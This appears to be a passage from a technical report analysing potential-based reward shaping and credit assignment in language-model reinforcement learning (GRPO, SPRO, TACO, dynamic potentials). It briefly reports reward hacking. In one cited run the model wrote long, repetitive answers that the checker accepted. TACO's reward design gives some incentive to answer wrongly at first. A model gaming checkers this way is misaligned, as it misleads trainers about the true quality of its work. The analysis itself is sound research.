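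This result assumes that the samples come from the model in training. Han and Hu explain that in practice the model may have changed since it wrote the answers, and that the program that generates text and the one that trains the model may compute slightly different probabilities. Trainers correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and they often clip ratios that are far from 1. With clipped ratios, the effect of a baseline no longer averages to zero. Suppose the old model wrote C1 with probability 0.4, the new model writes it with probability 0.6, and the trainer clips the ratios of 1.5 and 0.67 to 1.2 and 0.8. A constant credit of 1 then gives an average update of −0.096, so subtracting a potential of 1.3 adds about 0.125 in favour of C1. Here the error favours C1, the correct answer, but with a negative potential it would favour D.

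### The potential as a starting value

Some algorithms learn values instead of adjusting probabilities directly. Q-learning keeps a table estimating the future return of every action in every state, and updates an entry after each move. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), while the other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. Given the same experience, both learners make identical updates.

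The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as most do. Wiewiora concludes that a designer who uses a table can initialize it with the potentials instead of changing the reward.

The equivalence also shows how a poor potential can slow learning. When the task is to reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Optimistic starting values keep that time polynomial in deterministic environments.

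Some language-model trainers use a critic, a network that predicts the reward-to-go from each prefix. A token's credit then depends on how much its reward and the next prediction together exceed the previous prediction. With a potential-based bonus, an accurate critic learns V(h) − αΦ(h) instead of V(h). Before the last step, where the only reward is the bonus, the credit is

αΦ(next) − αΦ(h) + [V(next) − αΦ(next)] − [V(h) − αΦ(h)] = V(next) − V(h).

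Because the bonus cancels, it can affect the credit only while the critic is still inaccurate. In practice, critics are neural networks, where correcting one prediction also changes others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns against assuming that Wiewiora's result holds for them. It cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

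### Credit without the later rewards

Now suppose the trainer credits a token with the outcome and its own step reward, but leaves out the step rewards that follow. The credit for adding a to the prefix h is

R(y) + αΦ(h + a) − αΦ(h).

The last term is a baseline, but αΦ(h + a) depends on the choice of a, and no later reward cancels it. So training makes the model more likely to produce prefixes with high potentials.

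Leaving later rewards out of a step's credit can make a safe bonus harmful. With the terminal potentials set to zero, the step from C to C1 gets a reward of −1.3, the step from C to D gets 0.8, and the line after D gets −2.1. If the credit includes later rewards, C1 gets 1 − 1.3α and D gets 0.8α − 2.1α = −1.3α, so C1 leads by 1 for any α. Without the later rewards, D gets 0.8α, which exceeds C1's credit when α is above 1/2.1, or about 0.476. Training then favours D, the bogus check, even though every answer has a total bonus of zero.

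Leaving out later rewards can also be deliberate, as in the prover method of Setlur and colleagues, where the prover would otherwise have no influence on the average update. SPRO, from *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), has a similar effect, though less obviously. Its step reward comes from the language model itself and is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model. Each token's credit includes the running total of these rewards up to and including that token.

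In the running total, the rewards earned before a token act as a baseline, so only the token's own reward affects the average direction of the update. If we ignore clipping and the weighting of answers by length, crediting tokens this way pushes the model further from its starting point. Many trainers penalise this drift. The bonus instead reinforces the changes that training has already made, good or bad, which may speed up learning when the outcome reward has moved the model in a useful direction. Wu and colleagues report 12.9% higher test accuracy than with GRPO on the outcome reward alone, and the same performance in 29% of the computing time.

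### Rewards computed with hindsight

A trainer can safely drop the rewards that came before a token only if they were already fixed when the model chose that token. Mean subtraction and attention-based splitting break this condition, because both compute the reward for an early token from the complete answer.

Two tokens are enough to show the problem. Treat the lines A, A1 and A2 as single tokens, and suppose for the moment that A1 and A2 get the same outcome reward. After mean subtraction, A earns 0.05 and A1 earns −0.05 in one answer, while A earns 0.15 and A2 earns −0.15 in the other. Both totals are zero, so the bonus should not favour either answer. But if the trainer drops the reward for the first token, the second token's credit is −0.05 for A1 and −0.15 for A2. If the model writes each half the time, and the update is ½ times the credit for A1 and −½ times the credit for A2, the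 average update is

½ × ½ × (−0.05) − ½ × ½ × (−0.15) = 0.025

in favour of A1. The first token's rewards would have contributed −0.025 and cancelled this. They can't be dropped here because they depend on the second token.

In general, the second of two tokens gets a credit of (F₂ − F₁)/2, where F₁ and F₂ are the grader's original scores. The credits for two possible second tokens therefore differ by half the difference in their scores. This difference favours the correct answer here, but it would favour the wrong one if the grader had scored A2 higher.

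Attention-based splitting has the same problem. Suppose two answers share their first token and both score 1, but the second token gets 80% of the attention in one and 40% in the other. Reward-to-go then credits these second tokens with 0.8 and 0.4, so the model learns to prefer the one that got more attention.

The trainer can remove the bias by crediting every token with the total bonus for the whole text. But with mean subtraction that total is always zero, so the bonus disappears from every update. Any effect of mean subtraction on this kind of training therefore comes from the bias. Forbes and colleagues' earlier schedules avoid the problem because they subtract a bonus only after the agent has earned it, so each reward depends only on what has happened so far.

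### Credit from the worst step

The minimum-based method in *Stop Summation* also uses hindsight. Cheng and colleagues credit every step up to and including the worst one with the lowest score in the answer, and every later step with zero. Their code approximates this rule by replacing each score rᵢ with

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T), summed over all steps j,

where T is 0.1. The sum includes later steps, so the reward for an early step changes when a later one scores badly.

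Giving credit only to the lowest-scoring step can reverse the preference between two options for the next step. Suppose the first step scores 0.3 and the second could score 0.9 or 0.2. If the second scores 0.9, the first step is the lowest, so the second gets no credit. If the second scores 0.2, it is the lowest and gets a credit of 0.2. The model therefore learns to prefer the worse option, even though it lowers the minimum from 0.3 to 0.2. Giving bad steps negative scores avoids this particular reversal. If the worse option scored −0.2, its credit would be −0.2, compared with 0 for the better one. In the training example that Cheng and colleagues illustrate, the process reward model gives the incorrect steps negative scores.

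The minimum has the advantage that the credit can't grow with the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on two other models besides Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose training collapsed with summed scores. The figures are average accuracy on the same five mathematics benchmarks, using the best saved version of each trained model.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
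|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 33.5% |
| Outcome only | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Minimum step score | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| Minimum step score and outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 43.3% |

The minimum score alone does about as well as the outcome reward, and combining the two does better on both models. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, soon after the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. Limiting the credit for each step did not protect against an error in the outcome reward.

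### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO doesn't need a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the answer. If every answer has the same total bonus C, each reward and the group mean both rise by αC, so the bonus cancels exactly.

The group mean includes the answer being scored, so it is not strictly a baseline. Han and Hu show that, before the division, using it instead of the mean of the other answers only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers, which is equivalent to a slightly lower learning rate.

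Scoring whole answers also removes all information about individual steps. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, therefore includes a version of the algorithm that uses step rewards. It pools the step rewards from all the answers in a group, subtracts their mean from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Each token's credit is the sum of the adjusted rewards from its step onwards.

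Subtracting a mean from every step takes more from an answer with more steps. If every answer has a total bonus of C and the average answer has n̄ steps, the mean step reward is C/n̄. Before the division by the standard deviation, an answer with n steps is left with

C − n × C/n̄ = C(1 − n/n̄).

Suppose the group contains the four finished answers of the running example once each, so n̄ is 2.75.

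| Finished answer | Steps | Adjusted total if C = 2 | Adjusted total if C = 0 | Adjusted total if C = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 2 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| A2 (wrong) | 2 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| C1 (correct) | 3 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| D1 (wrong) | 4 | −0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |

Any constant total of step rewards would leave the best policy unchanged, but only a total of zero is neutral in training. A positive total favours answers with few steps, and a negative one favours answers with many.

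Cheng and colleagues observed this preference for fewer steps when they subtracted the average step reward of the other answers from each step's reward. Among answers with equal total rewards, those with more steps lost more, and the model eventually wrote its whole solution as one very long step. They fixed this by adding up the rewards from each token onwards before subtracting a single number from the sum, so an extra step no longer increases the amount subtracted.

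SPRO compares the running totals of different answers only at the same position. If only one answer reaches a position, its running total equals the average there, so it contributes no credit. Wu and colleagues designed this comparison to avoid favoring longer or shorter answers, but, as shown above, it leaves out later rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates another difficulty when total bonuses are unequal. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers with total rewards of 0 and 0.001. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, these rewards become −1 and 1, the same values a wrong and a correct answer with rewards of 0 and 1 would get. Software often adds a small number to the divisor, which weakens the effect. Even so, a bonus weight small enough to keep every wrong answer below every correct one can still strongly affect training when all the sampled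 answers are wrong.

### TACO and the limits of its proof

*TACO* trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The trainer makes the model answer just before the code runs and again after the model has examined the result. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an unreadable one 0. The reward for running the code is the second score minus the first, so it is 2 if the answer changes from wrong to correct.

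This reward is a difference of potentials, where the potential is the score of the model's current answer. The appendix proves policy invariance for such differences when the terminal potential is zero, but calls the result "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". One reason is that the trainer compares the differences within a group of answers, as GRPO does, and applies the result to the whole response instead of adding each difference to the reward for its step. The other is that the forced answer only approximates the value of the state.

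The method departs from the theorem in two further ways. When the tool makes the answer worse, the trainer switches off the tool reward and uses only the outcome reward, so it no longer uses the full potential difference. The method also leaves out the change in potential before the tool call and the deduction at the end. As a result, among runs that use the tool and end correctly, one that starts with a wrong answer gets a tool reward of 2, and one that was already correct gets 0. The trainer also applies this reward to the reasoning before the tool call, which gives the model some incentive to answer wrongly at first. The tool reward's weight of only 0.15 limits this incentive.

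In *TACO*, rewarding the difference between the two scores still worked better than rewarding their sum, with average accuracy on five benchmarks of 72.0% versus 67.5%. The sum rewards the model for writing its answer early, since both forced answers can then copy it. Copying the same answer raises both scores equally, so it does not increase the difference. *TACO* does not claim that using the difference reduces noise in training, and notes that it may increase the noise.

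### Potentials that change during training

So far, this report has treated the potential as a fixed function of the prefix. In practice, a trainer may keep improving the process reward model, or estimate the potential from the current model's chance of success. Researchers disagree about whether the guarantee still holds in these cases.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that it does if the trainer uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

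F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. Suppose B has a potential of 0.6 when the model reaches it, and an update raises the potential to 0.9 before the next step. The next step must still subtract 0.6. Every intermediate potential then cancels as before, and only the potential of the starting state remains, provided the potential at the end is zero. The potentials never have to settle, and Devlin and Kudenko use random ones that keep changing in their demonstration. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, however, because a starting value can't include changes that come later.

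Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and want to freeze their length forecast, because the standard guarantee does not apply directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* likewise warns that the 2012 result requires a particular structure and does not cover arbitrary bonuses that change over time.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on the 2012 result. They train simulated robots with a potential learned from a vision-language model's comparisons of images, and update it throughout training. After each update, they recompute the rewards of all the moves stored for reuse. The potential is zero at the end of an episode and below 0.9 elsewhere, so the reward of 1 for reaching the goal stays positive after the previous state's potential is subtracted.

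*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the terms no longer cancel if the trainer updates only the potential of the state the agent enters and keeps the old potential of the state it leaves. In the example, B would add 0.9 on entry and subtract 0.6 on exit, so every answer that passes through B would gain 0.3. Recomputing both potentials restores the cancellation, but each update gives the learner a new shaped problem. Each problem uses a single fixed potential, so by the original 1999 theorem, shaping doesn't change its best policy. The theorem doesn't establish that a learner with stored experience and a neural critic will find that policy.

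For text, much of the disagreement disappears if the trainer waits until an answer is complete, scores all its prefixes with one version of the process reward model, and sets the terminal potential to zero. The step rewards for each answer then add up to −Φ(x), which is the same for all answers to prompt x scored by that version. If the trainer also uses each batch of new answers only once and has no critic, the potential remains a baseline at every update, even if the next batch uses a different version. A changing potential is harder to handle with a critic, because the critic has learned to predict R − αΦ for the old potential and needs more training after every change.

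The order of scoring and updating also matters. If the trainer updates the process reward model on a batch of answers before using it to score the same batch, the potential of a prefix can depend on the tokens that the language model wrote after that prefix. The potential is then no longer a baseline, and the hindsight bias returns. Scoring the batch before the update avoids this.
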